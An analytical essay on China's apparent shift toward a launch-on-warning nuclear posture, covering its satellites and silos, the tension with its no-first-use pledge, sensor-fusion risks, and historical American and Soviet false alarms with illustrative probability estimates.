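For most of its nuclear history, China planned to absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate, with a force that Soviet and American planners would have considered far too small. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026) traces this approach to the program's founders. Premier Zhou Enlai said in 1957 that the force "should not be large". A year later Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany. In 2019 China still had only about 290 warheads, fewer than half of them on missiles that could reach the American mainland.

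Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. It also stored its warheads apart from its missiles, which, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, would have delayed retaliation for hours or possibly days. Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, found that Chinese launch exercises assume an enemy has already struck and left the area radioactive (cited in Cheng 2025, *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, a paper for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory).

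These practices made false alarms almost harmless, because the missiles carried no warheads and leaders in Beijing did not have to decide anything within minutes. But China could retaliate only with the weapons that survived a first strike. Glaser and Fetter estimated in 2016 that about ten Chinese warheads would reach the United States after an American first strike. Mao would presumably have considered ten enough, but China's current leaders apparently do not.

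### What a launch before impact requires

*The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook by China's Academy of Military Sciences, gives the clearest Chinese description of early-warning counterstrike in its 2013 edition. It describes a rapid nuclear counterattack after China has established that an enemy has launched nuclear missiles at it, but "before the enemy nuclear payloads have reached their targets" and exploded. The textbook limits this to cases where conditions allow and the launch is necessary, so it describes an option rather than a standing rule.

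To be able to launch on warning, China needs sensors, fast command links, and some missiles that carry their warheads in peacetime. Launching on warning could save most of its silo missiles. Suppose China has 100 loaded silos and the United States aims two warheads at each. At the 96 percent success rate that Press gives for attacks on Russian silos, about four missiles would survive. If China launched in time, nearly all 100 might escape. Chinese silos may be harder or softer than Russian ones, but the difference would have to be very large to make waiting look attractive.

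China would have little time to decide whether to launch. If an alert reached a command center four minutes after an American launch, and Chinese missiles needed seven minutes to get clear, as RAND once allowed for Minuteman, a 30-minute attack would leave about 19 minutes for radar confirmation, assessment and a decision. A submarine missile with a 15-minute flight would leave about four minutes. The shorter time is probably more relevant, because missiles fired at China from the American Midwest would pass over Russia, which gives the United States a reason to use submarines instead. Cheng quotes Hans Kristensen, who tracks nuclear forces, as expecting a Chinese posture of this kind to allow "a couple of minutes of deliberation".

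### Satellites, silos and a salvo

Most of the public evidence comes from the Department of War's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, which came out in December 2025 and mainly covers 2024. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The report's wording matters because American intelligence analysts use "probably" and "likely" for judgments they think are more likely right than wrong, and "very likely" for firmer ones.

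| Subject | What the Department of War reports | Its wording |
|---|---|---|
| Overall progress | China moved closer to an early-warning counterstrike capability in 2024 | "probably" |
| Satellites | China added two, with infrared sensors, in 2024 and early 2025 | "probably" for the expansion, "likely" for the sensors |
| Speed of warning | Detection within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert at a command center within three to four minutes | "reportedly" |
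| Large radars | They can check the satellites' alerts and add data | "probably" |
| Silos | More than 100 contain DF-31-class missiles | "likely" |
| Purpose of those missiles | To support early-warning counterstrike | "very likely" |
| Salvo of December 2024 | China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession | stated as fact |

The warning-speed figures are the most precise in the table but among the least certain, because "reportedly" means the department is repeating someone else's claim. If the claim is right, China's satellites are fast enough, and getting the alert to the command center takes longer than detecting the launch.

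China describes the satellites as communications test satellites. Cheng lists three earlier ones that outside analysts believe provide missile warning, and argues that the lack of public information about them suggests they are not purely civilian, though secrecy alone is weak evidence for any particular mission. Russia's involvement makes the general aim of early warning more plausible. Baev (2026) notes that in 2019 President Putin named China's strategic early-warning system as an area for Russian support. The radars are harder to disguise. Cheng gives sites in five provinces and regions, from Xinjiang in the far west to Shandong and Zhejiang on the coast. The Department of War says the radars can detect missiles thousands of kilometers away.

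Since 2020 China has built some 320 silos for solid-fueled missiles in three desert fields, by Zhang's count. If just over 100 were loaded when the department made its estimate, about two-thirds were empty. The empty silos could instead serve as decoys. An attacker who did not know which silos held missiles would have to aim at all 320, which at two warheads per silo would take 640 warheads instead of 200. Carter's planned shelters for the MX missile relied on the same principle. But unless the attacker runs out of warheads, the decoys do not save any more missiles. If the attack destroyed 96 percent of the silos, about 13 would survive, and about four of those would hold missiles, the same number as without the decoys. The silos therefore make far more sense with a warning system than without one, which supports the department's judgment of their purpose.

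The salvo is more ambiguous. The crews fired from a training center toward western China, and the Department of War takes this as a sign that China can launch several silo missiles rapidly. Nothing in its account suggests that a satellite alert triggered the launch or that the crews had no notice. Rapid fire would also be useful to a state that planned to wait for the first explosions before retaliating. Korobushin's argument about fast Soviet missiles has the same weakness.

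A second test has attracted more attention but is weaker evidence of a move toward early-warning counterstrike. In September 2024, China fired a missile about 11,000 kilometers from Hainan island into the Pacific, its first such ocean test since 1980. Decker Eveleth, an analyst at the research organization CNA, suggested that the test might have simulated an early-warning counterstrike and shown Chinese leaders that their missiles worked. The Department of War thinks China was probably practicing a show of force and checking the missile at full range. Because China had notified several governments beforehand, the test reveals little about how it would respond to a surprise attack.

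Other evidence suggests that the force is less ready than it looks. The same report links corruption in military procurement to malfunctioning silo lids, which would be a serious problem for missiles that must launch within minutes. In March 2024 He Weidong, then one of China's two most senior officers, criticized poor equipment and false reports to the leadership. A year later the authorities reportedly detained him as well. If China's leaders cannot trust their generals' readiness reports, they may not know how many of their missiles would launch.

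### Capability, training and policy

Three studies seem to disagree about how far China has moved toward launch on warning. Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, written for the Pentagon's threat reduction agency, found that China had all the elements of a "rudimentary" launch-on-warning capability but did not appear to have changed its posture yet. The Department of War reports progress in China's "attempts to achieve" the capability. Cheng, in a study from a national laboratory, considers China "likely" to be adopting the posture.

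The three assessments are largely compatible. Logan and Saunders finished their study in July 2025, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *China Nuclear Capabilities Research*, so they did not have the Pentagon's December report. They also asked whether the main parts of a system existed, while the Pentagon seems to have meant a system that works reliably. Cheng was judging the direction of change. All of them would probably accept that China could attempt some form of launch on warning and that nobody outside China has shown that it plans to.

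The question of policy depends partly on whether China keeps warheads on its missiles. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which Cheng cites, estimated in 2024 that China had fitted about 24 warheads to missiles. The Pentagon reported the same year that China kept part of its missile force at heightened readiness, with high-alert drills, while the rest stayed in peacetime status with warheads stored separately. If the estimate was right, China could have launched at most about 24 warheads on a surprise warning, however many silos it had filled. A count of silos containing missiles can therefore greatly overstate what China could launch on an ordinary day, although the number of fitted warheads may well have grown since 2024, and in a crisis China could fit more before any attack came.

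The total stockpile is an even poorer guide. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate about 600 warheads, and Zhang gives 620. Foreign Affairs' *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe* (2026) cites American assessments that the stockpile has almost tripled since 2019, whereas Zhang says it has more than doubled. The current figures are close, but the growth estimates differ because the Pentagon started from a count in the low 200s and Zhang from 290.

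China has not announced an early-warning counterstrike posture. Its published texts, like its satellites, suggest that it is moving toward one, but they don't settle the question. In a 2015 defense white paper, the government said it would improve strategic early warning to deter others from using or threatening nuclear weapons against China. Zhao (2015), in *Strategic Warning and China's Nuclear Posture*, took this as a sign that China might be developing a warning system. China was building one, but early warning can also be used to alert missile defenses, move leaders to shelters and get mobile launchers out of their garrisons.

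The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* omits the 2013 edition's passage about firing before impact, but calls for missiles that stay on fairly high alert and can launch soon after an order. Cheng infers that China wants the readiness without committing itself to launching before impact. A simpler explanation may be that the two editions come from rival institutions, in which case the omission need not reflect a change of mind. Cheng attributes both to the Academy of Military Sciences, but the Jamestown Foundation lists National Defense University Press as the publisher of the 2020 edition.

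Engineers at the Rocket Force's university have been more explicit. In articles from 2016 to 2020, they described early-warning counterstrike as a new form of active defense, worked out how to measure its effectiveness, and argued that it would let China respond without first suffering a nuclear explosion. Their work is good evidence that the military was preparing for the option. But engineers do not decide when China launches, and Gregory Kulacki, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy whom Cheng cites, warns that even official military textbooks do not necessarily express the leadership's views.

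China therefore probably has a basic early-warning counterstrike capability, and crews are training in parts of it. It is unknown whether Xi Jinping has approved a rule for using it. Prior approval matters less in a crisis than in peacetime, because a leader with working sensors and armed missiles can adopt the policy during an attack.

### Why China would want it

Zhang argues that the buildup and the accompanying interest in prompt launch followed a change in China's main adversary. In the 1980s China had almost no ability to retaliate against the United States, which was then close to being an ally. Chinese leaders judged their force sufficient once it could hit Soviet cities, and they stopped producing material for bombs. After 2011 Beijing came to see the United States as the main threat, and Xi's military reforms of 2015 and 2016 set the size of the new force. Zhang thinks China expanded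 its force mainly because it feared American counterforce strikes and missile defenses.

This history explains China's move better than technology alone does. China's missiles were vulnerable to an American attack for decades without alarming Beijing very much. The weakness became urgent when Chinese leaders thought a rival might exploit it. The timing also fits reasonably well, since the 2013 textbook and the 2015 white paper both appeared after the change that Zhang describes.

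Conventional weapons add to China's doubts about whether it could retaliate. *Launch-On-Warning and China's Nuclear Posture*, from the Institute of Chinese Studies in Delhi, lists American precision strike and surveillance alongside missile defense as threats that might lead China to adopt launch on warning. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese general, has said that worries about conventional strikes on China's nuclear forces are one reason some Chinese want to abandon no first use. Under that policy, China can use nuclear weapons only after a nuclear attack, so a conventional attack could destroy its nuclear missiles without permitting a nuclear response.

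Other analysts put more weight on politics. Livermore's Center for Global Security Research, where Cheng worked, has described the buildup as part of Xi's effort to gain a "dominant position" in the world. Zhao sees both insecurity and ambition, and believes that the closed circle of loyalists around Xi has weakened expert debate, making rapid expansion easier. Zhao (2024) also reports in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* that Chinese officials increasingly want to stabilize political relations with Washington before discussing nuclear weapons.

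A desire for status may explain China's missile parades and perhaps part of its warhead count, but it explains the warning system much less well. China gains no prestige from a satellite it passes off as a communications test, or from a faster link to a command center. Such spending makes sense mainly for a state that doubts its missiles would survive a first strike.

China's aims over Taiwan are harder to separate from its desire for a nuclear force that can survive an attack. The Department of War thinks Beijing "probably increasingly" wants its nuclear weapons to limit outside involvement in a conventional war, as well as to deter a nuclear attack. Defense Priorities, a Washington research group that favors a more restrained foreign policy, says China wants to avoid American coercion, especially over Taiwan, and is not seeking superiority. Either aim would require the same missiles. If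 the United States could disarm China, it could threaten to do so during a war over the island. Once it cannot, China is safer from American nuclear threats and also freer to use force. Satellite images of missile silos cannot show which of these two benefits Chinese leaders care about more.

Zhao (2026) argues in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* that China and the United States each consider their own policy a response to the other's and often do not realize how threatening it looks. Zhao writes that Chinese analysts treat Washington's interest in damage limitation, and American academic debates about whether the United States could disarm its rivals, as proof that it plans to fight nuclear wars. American officials reject this and present damage limitation as a rational use of superior capabilities. American strategists, meanwhile, expect China to threaten nuclear escalation if it is losing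 a conventional war.

Concern about survivability is the best single explanation of why China is building early warning, but it does not explain the whole buildup. A government worried only about its missiles surviving an attack could have put all the new ones on mobile launchers, which an attacker has to find, instead of building more than 300 fixed silos. Silos may have been quicker and cheaper to build, and their missiles are easier to control from Beijing. But choosing them left China with a larger force that depends more on early launch than its old one did.

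China's submarines have so far done little to ease doubts about its ability to retaliate. On July 6, 2026, China tested what Kristensen and colleagues believe was a JL-2 submarine-launched missile at full range for the first time. It flew more than 7,200 kilometers, which is far enough to reach Alaska and Hawaii from waters near China, but not the continental United States. The Pentagon believes longer-range JL-3s have already replaced the JL-2s on patrol, but Zhang still considers the submarine force one of the real limitations of China's arsenal.

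### Whether it fits no first use

In a November 2025 white paper, China repeated that it would keep its nuclear forces "at the minimum level required for national security" and would not use them first. Liang (2026) reported for the Arms Control Association that the paper came as American intelligence alleged that China had put missiles in a third of its new silos. A larger force does not break the no-first-use pledge, and Defense Priorities considers the buildup compatible with it. Launching on warning is harder to reconcile with the pledge.

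Chinese officials and military writers have taken opposite positions on whether launch on warning violates China's no-first-use pledge. The 2013 textbook states that firing before the enemy's warheads explode is consistent with the pledge, and the Rocket Force engineers assume the same when they define the counterstrike as a response to an enemy's first strike. According to Cheng, who cites a 2019 article by Kulacki, Fu Cong, then the head of arms control at the foreign ministry, said that launch on warning would violate the pledge and called on every nuclear-armed state to give it up.

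If the warning is correct, the textbook has the better argument. An enemy that has launched nuclear missiles has already used them in any ordinary sense, and few people would say that China had fired first because its missiles left the ground before the enemy's landed. If the warning is false, China will have started a nuclear war while believing that it was keeping its no-first-use pledge. The pledge applies "at any time and under any circumstances", but under launch on warning China can keep it only if its sensors are accurate.

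Conventional attacks also pose a problem because sensors cannot detect what kind of warhead a missile carries. Under ride-out, Chinese officers could examine the craters to find out whether the explosions had been nuclear, but under early-warning counterstrike they would have to guess, and could answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons. Cheng lists this mistake among the posture's risks. Cruise missiles and stealth aircraft pose a greater problem because they give off little heat and do not follow a predictable path. The Jamestown Foundation finds that Chinese military writers mostly want to detect them so that air defenses can shoot them down, not to trigger retaliation, which is reassuring if practice matches the writing.

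Chinese military literature already contained some exceptions to the no-first-use pledge. A 2004 manual for the missile force discussed "lowering the threshold of nuclear deterrence", meaning making nuclear threats, if an enemy used conventional weapons to attack nuclear plants or major cities, or to threaten the government's survival. The same manual reaffirmed no first use, and Kulacki thinks the passage may have been a bluff. Cheng concludes that China still observes the policy but might reconsider it if the regime's survival were at stake.

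Fu made his statement before China began building its silo fields. If his view still holds, Beijing would have to explain why it is adopting a practice that its own diplomat condemned, which may be one reason it has said nothing. Silence also reduces the deterrence the posture could provide, but American planners have probably learned enough about it from the satellites, silos and Pentagon reports.

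### Combining the sensors

China has both infrared satellites and large radars, so it could follow the American two-sensor rule, known as dual phenomenology. Analysts at the Jamestown Foundation doubt that it will. They found that Chinese researchers are much more interested in fusing the two streams of data, often with machine learning, to get a single assessment that is faster and more accurate. One such study was written by researchers with links to a missile test complex at Korla, in Xinjiang, where China also has one of its large radars.

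Fusion saves time, and it can reduce the effect of noise in a single sensor and keep the system working if one fails. The danger is that the combined result may hide a disagreement between the sensors, as a simplified example shows.

Suppose the software starts with odds of one to a million that an attack is under way. One night, the satellite's reading is 10,000 times as likely in an attack as without one, and the radar's is 1,000 times as likely. Multiplying the starting odds by both figures gives ten to one, or about 91 percent. Another night, a faulty satellite produces a reading that the software rates as 100 million times as likely in an attack, while the radar's reading is ten times as likely if there is no attack. The odds are again ten to one. An officer who sees only "91 percent" cannot tell whether both sensors point to an attack or one has malfunctioned. Dual phenomenology would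 rule out the second alarm because the radar did not confirm the satellite's reading.

Better software would treat a radar that detects nothing as much stronger evidence against an attack. It could also display each sensor's result beside the combined one, and the Jamestown Foundation accepts that combining the data does not rule out an independent check. But nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack to train the software on. Engineers have to use tests and simulations, and the most important faults may be ones they did not think to simulate. Some Chinese analysts are more optimistic and expect AI to help distinguish real attacks from false alarms, which would give leaders more time.

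The military's incentives seem to favor speed. A 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that the writers worried mainly about false negatives, meaning attacks that a system misses. American military analysts were less concerned with these. More recently, according to the Jamestown Foundation, the head of an office in the Rocket Force's equipment research academy won praise for removing security measures that slowed down command and control. Nobody has said which measures he removed, so the change may have been harmless, but the praise suggests that the force was not very worried about launching by mistake.

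Some Chinese experts worry about false alarms. In 2021 a writer in PLA Daily, the armed forces' newspaper, used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, warned in 2024 that higher readiness among all the major powers would make false alarms more likely. He was criticizing American policy, though the Jamestown Foundation reads him as indirectly criticizing China's too. Researchers at the Air Force Early Warning Academy have studied what causes false detections by infrared satellites and how to filter them out. Xi has publicly agreed with President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Jamestown's analysts consider an automated Chinese system unlikely.

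Their conclusion that China "likely lacks" the safeguard of dual phenomenology goes further than this evidence allows. Papers on sensor fusion describe how to recognize a missile but don't cover what an officer must confirm before alerting Xi. American defense engineers have published work on fusion for decades, and somebody who read only their journals might conclude that the United States had no two-sensor rule either. That rule is public because American officials have talked about it, while Chinese officials have not discussed their own requirements. The analysts admit that they cannot judge with high confidence whether China has such a rule. They would change their view if they found that fused results only advised the people assessing an attack, that separate software judged each type of sensor, or that Chinese leaders had begun to discuss false alarms, but they have seen few signs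 of any of these.

Having a person make the final decision would not fully make up for a missing check. Cheng expects Xi to keep the launch decision to himself, since he has centralized power and purged the missile force's commanders. Xi would then have a few minutes to judge a warning from officers he may not trust, and he could question it only if they could tell him which sensors had detected the attack.

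## How a false alarm could become a war

Four things have to happen before a false alarm starts a nuclear war. A sensor or computer produces a false sign of an attack. The sign gets past the software and officers who screen such reports. Nobody finds the mistake before the last moment when a launch order would still save the missiles. Finally, a leader believes the warning and gives the order.

The first two steps together determine how often a serious false alarm occurs, so the yearly risk is

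risk per year = serious false alarms per year × share still unresolved at the deadline × chance that leaders then launch

Suppose, for illustration, that a serious false alarm occurs once in ten years, that 5 percent of such alarms are still unresolved at the deadline, and that leaders would launch in 10 percent of those cases. The risk is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 1 in 2,000 a year. If short warning and high tension raise both percentages to 30, the risk becomes 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 1 in 110 a year, which is 18 times as high even though the sensors are no worse. One month of crisis at that rate carries more risk than a full year at the lower rate.

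Each percentage applies only to the alarms that reach that stage. A false alarm that experts cannot explain within 15 minutes is probably more convincing than most, so leaders would be more likely to act on it.

American records show that the early filters stop most false alarms. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), the Senate report on the alarms of June 1980, counts the conference calls that officers held to assess warning data. Between January 1979 and June 1980 there were 3,703 routine calls and 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four alarms went to a second-level call, a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. No alarm had ever gone to the third level, which brings in the president.

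### Why the same alarm is more convincing in a crisis

How far leaders should believe an alarm depends partly on how likely an attack seemed before it sounded. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, combines that earlier estimate, called the prior, with the new evidence:

chance that the alarm is real = (prior × detection rate) / (prior × detection rate + (1 − prior) × false alarm rate)

Suppose a warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of raising a false alarm in any given hour, or roughly one false alarm a year. In quiet times, leaders might put the chance of an attack in a given hour at one in a million. If the alarm sounded, it would have only about a 1 percent chance of being real. In a severe crisis, they might put the chance of an attack at one in a thousand, and the same alarm would have about a 91 percent chance of being real.

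An alarm is more likely to be real in a crisis, when an attack is more likely. Suppose a million crisis hours include 1,000 in which an attack occurs, and the warning system reports 990 of them. The other 999,000 hours produce about 100 false alarms, so 990 of the 1,090 alarms are real. If a million quiet hours include one attack and also produce about 100 false alarms, roughly one alarm in 100 is real.

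False alarms are no more frequent in the crisis, but leaders have much more reason to believe them. If a leader is 91 percent confident that an attack is real and thinks a mistaken war would be ten times as bad as losing the ability to retaliate, the case for launching is about as strong as the case for waiting.

The 91 percent is accurate only if the estimate of one in a thousand is, and nobody can check that estimate. If frightened leaders believe it while the true chance of an attack is still one in a million, about 99 out of 100 of the alarms they consider 91 percent certain will be false.

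If a second, independent sensor of the same quality detects nothing, the crisis figure falls from 91 percent to about 9 percent. But American procedures may have weakened this check in a crisis. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, quote Bruce Blair's finding that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and "strategic intelligence", meaning judgments about whether an attack was likely. Positive signs from any two were enough for a high-confidence warning, so one faulty sensor could have been enough during a period of tension. In a crisis, NORAD would also have treated the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it.

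It is reasonable to take tension into account, but not to give it the same weight as a second sensor. In the example, the crisis multiplies the odds of an attack by about 1,000, while a positive report from a second sensor would multiply them by 9,900. Blair was describing Cold War practice, and the current rules are secret.

### American false alarms

The table lists the best-documented alarms on both sides.

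| Date | Cause | How far it went | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 13, 1978 | A Soviet radar commander ran a training attack on the live computer | The General Staff's command center | The early-warning army's command center called it off |
| November 9, 1979 | A test attack appeared on live American displays | A second-level conference; fighters and a command aircraft took off | Satellites and radars showed no attack |
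| June 3 and 6, 1980 | A faulty chip in an American communications computer | A second-level conference on June 3; bomber crews started their engines on both days | Sensors showed no attack, and the displays made no sense |
| September 26, 1983 | Soviet satellite software misread a signal in difficult light | Apparently the General Staff's command center | The duty officer found no visual confirmation and reported a false alarm |
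| January 25, 1995 | A Norwegian research rocket appeared on Russian radar | A command center in Moscow, and possibly President Boris Yeltsin | Unclear; no account describes a preliminary command |

Real objects caused two of the four American alarms that reached the second level. On October 3, 1979, a falling rocket body registered on radar as a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. William Odom, the White House officer who had criticized the launch-on-warning option, joined the conference call at four in the morning. He found it "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes he thought were left, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The following March, Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. One flew on an unusual path, and its possible impact points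 included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*.

The other two alarms began inside NORAD's computers. On November 9, 1979, test software that simulated a Soviet attack made the live displays show a mass raid that included more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) includes a record that NORAD had already asked for a separate computer for such tests but had not received the money.

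Officers recognized the mistake because they could see data from the sensors as well as NORAD's processed display. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, explained the alarm to President Carter in a memorandum in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Within a minute, officials at the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command had noticed that the satellites were working normally and showed no launches. They judged the attack false in less than six minutes, and Brown said that no American nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. It also helped that tensions were low and that there was some skepticism from the start, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes.

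Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom phoned a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive places the call in November 1979, and Gates's mention of exercise tapes fits that date. The hour fits June 3, 1980 better, because the first false display appeared at 2:26 that morning. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski and may have combined the two alarms. If the story is even roughly right, Brzezinski nearly reported an all-out attack to the president when the sensors had detected none.

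The June alarms came from messages that NORAD sent constantly to test its lines to the other command posts. These messages had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. Then a 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. The Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine missiles and, eighteen seconds later, many more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, while the Pentagon's display showed a different attack.

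Every command post soon concluded that the data were wrong, but the alert continued. The Pentagon's duty officer called the second-level conference, according to Hart and Goldwater, to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. An airborne command post in the Pacific then took off, although NORAD had already confirmed that nothing was coming. It took about half an hour to end the alert, longer than a submarine-launched missile would have needed to arrive.

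Three days later, NORAD ran the same computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the error returned. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, lists this as another second-level conference. But the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memorandum Odom wrote that day, says the alarm stayed below that level.

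NORAD then changed the message format and gave its officers a display of the messages they were sending, which they previously could not see. It also moved software testing to a separate site. These repairs were sensible, but they addressed faults that had already occurred. Brown warned Carter to expect another false alert eventually, caused by some unrelated malfunction.

Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war. They were right, since the sensor data contradicted the displays and nobody proposed a launch. But in 1985 a GAO witness told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". This concern had some basis, because the Strategic Air Command had told its duty officer to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of an attack. After the June alarms, it told him that under most conditions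 he should compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors.

According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticisms, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same errors could have ended worse if relations had been tenser or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time, as it had been in March 1980. A display fault that coincided with real launches would have been much harder to dismiss, because satellites would also have detected missiles.

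### Soviet and Russian false alarms

The Soviet alarm of January 1978 began as a demonstration during a senior party official's visit to a radar site in the Far East. According to Podvig, the unit's commander ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China. The alarm reached the General Staff, and the army's command center canceled it about seven minutes before the missiles were supposed to land. In March 1979 the system similarly processed the path of an American missile, used for calibration, as a real attack. Neither alarm activated the procedure for retaliation.

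Soviet officers could also ignore a false order. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent an automatic order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centers of the rocket forces. Only one center obeyed, and the others recognized the mistake. This is encouraging about false alarms, but a government that wants prompt retaliation might worry that so many of its commanders disregarded an order.

The most famous false alarm came on the night of September 26, 1983, when the computer at a satellite command center south of Moscow reported a missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, but the operators watching the satellite's picture could not see any missiles. Petrov reported that the alarm was false. He later said he had also doubted it because a surprise attack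 seemed unlikely even in that tense year, a real one would involve far more missiles, and the satellite system was too new to be trusted.

*Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (Global Issues, 2019) repeats the usual account that the world was very close to war that night. Podvig thinks this exaggerates the danger. Alarms reached the General Staff fairly often, he found no evidence that anyone there was preparing to act, and officers above Petrov would probably have recognized the error without him. Even if they had not, the worst result would have been a preliminary command.

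Podvig's argument has two weak points. He acknowledges that documents on Soviet accidents are almost nonexistent, so the lack of evidence about the General Staff means little. And a preliminary command was the worst possible outcome only if Soviet leaders would have waited for explosions before launching, but General Korobushin's account of the system contradicts this. Petrov's reasoning also depended on luck, because one of his best reasons for doubting the alarm was that it showed so few missiles. The American faults of 1979 and 1980 displayed hundreds or thousands, and a Soviet fault of that kind would have removed that reason.

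Podvig is still more convincing about how close the world came to war. Even if Petrov had believed the false alarm, several more people after him would have had to make the same mistake before a launch. But he was the first person to judge the warning, and a confident report of an attack from him would have made all their decisions harder.

The Norwegian rocket of 1995 was a Black Brant XII, larger than any rocket previously launched from its site on the island of Andøya. It rose to about 1,500 kilometers on a scientific flight toward the North Pole, in view of a Russian warning radar on the Kola peninsula. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators. The next day Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear suitcase to talk to his commanders.

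If Yeltsin was telling the truth, this is the only known case in which a false alarm reached a head of state as a possible attack. Barrett and colleagues treat it as such a case. Podvig doubts it happened, because no knowledgeable and disinterested source has confirmed that anyone activated the suitcases that day. There is also some evidence that officials demonstrated the suitcase to Yeltsin the next day.

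Yeltsin's statement is weak evidence if he had only just seen the equipment demonstrated. But Podvig accepts that the radar probably raised an alarm and that word of the launch reached Moscow. Relations were unusually good at the time, and Norway had announced the research rocket in advance, but even on Podvig's account it probably caused an alarm because a message did not get through.

### When both sides go on alert

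A false alarm can spread from one country to its rival. In a sequence described on the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's website, a country raises its readiness while it checks a warning. Its rival detects this and does the same, which the first country takes as confirmation of the warning.

Suppose an alarm during a quiet period leaves leaders thinking there is a 1 percent chance of an attack, and they order bomber crews to their aircraft. Twenty minutes later, intelligence reports that the rival's forces are going on alert. If such an alert is normally 20 times as likely before an attack as at other times, leaders who apply Bayes' rule will raise their estimate to about 17 percent. But the rival was reacting to their bombers and would have done so whether or not it had planned an attack, so its alert should not have changed their estimate. They could avoid the error only by realizing that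 they had caused the alert, which is difficult when both forces react within minutes.

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the American false alarm of November 1979 was "fraught with a tremendous danger". According to the National Security Archive, reporters asked the Pentagon after the alarms whether Soviet officers who noticed an American alert might set off a "chain reaction". An unnamed official would not rule it out and could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as America's.

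During the NATO exercise Able Archer in 1983, American officers may have prevented such a sequence. A declassified American review, described in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), found that the officers in charge had reduced the danger by doing nothing when they saw signs of an unusual Soviet alert, and that they had acted on instinct rather than "informed guidance". If they had raised their own alert as a precaution, Soviet officers who already suspected that the exercise was cover for an attack would have had more reason to believe it.

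Getting bombers off the ground or submarines out of port after a warning can be safer than doing nothing. More of the force will then survive if the warning is true, which makes it easier for leaders to wait before retaliating. A state with submarines already at sea has less need to take these steps.

### Estimates of the risk

Nobody can measure the chance of accidental nuclear war directly, but several researchers have tried to estimate it from the chances of the events that could lead to it. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) combined a mathematical model of the warning and launch sequence with NORAD's data on false alarms. They found that leaders in a major crisis would have almost no time to decide unless they adopted launch on warning. If they did adopt it, there would be about a 50 percent chance of a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack during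 a lengthy crisis.

Wallace and his colleagues estimated how often leaders would face a serious alarm that nobody had resolved in time. Their result is easy to misread as a 50 percent chance of war, but it covers only the first two terms of the risk formula. They did not estimate how often crises occur.

The result depends heavily on how long it takes to resolve an alarm. Barrett and colleagues later used a similar method, in which

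share unresolved = e^(−minutes available / average minutes needed to resolve an alarm)

Their *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) takes 3.5 minutes as the most likely average time to resolve an alarm. Its central figures for the time available are 16 minutes for Russian leaders who launch on warning against land-based missiles and 3.25 minutes for American leaders facing submarine missiles. About 1 percent of alarms would remain unresolved after 16 minutes, and about 40 percent after 3.25 minutes. NORAD held an average of about 140 calls a year on possible threats between 1977 and 1983, or about 12 in a 30-day crisis. At that rate, the chance that at least one alarm would remain unresolved during the crisis is about 11 percent for the Russian leaders and more than 99 percent for the American leaders.

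The formula's main weakness is its assumption that an alarm is equally likely to be resolved in any minute, which Barrett and his colleagues admit rests more on mathematical convenience than on data. Many false alarms would probably end several minutes in, when radar did not confirm what a satellite had reported. This would make long warnings safer than calculated, but it would not help with a submarine missile that arrives almost as soon as radar can confirm it.

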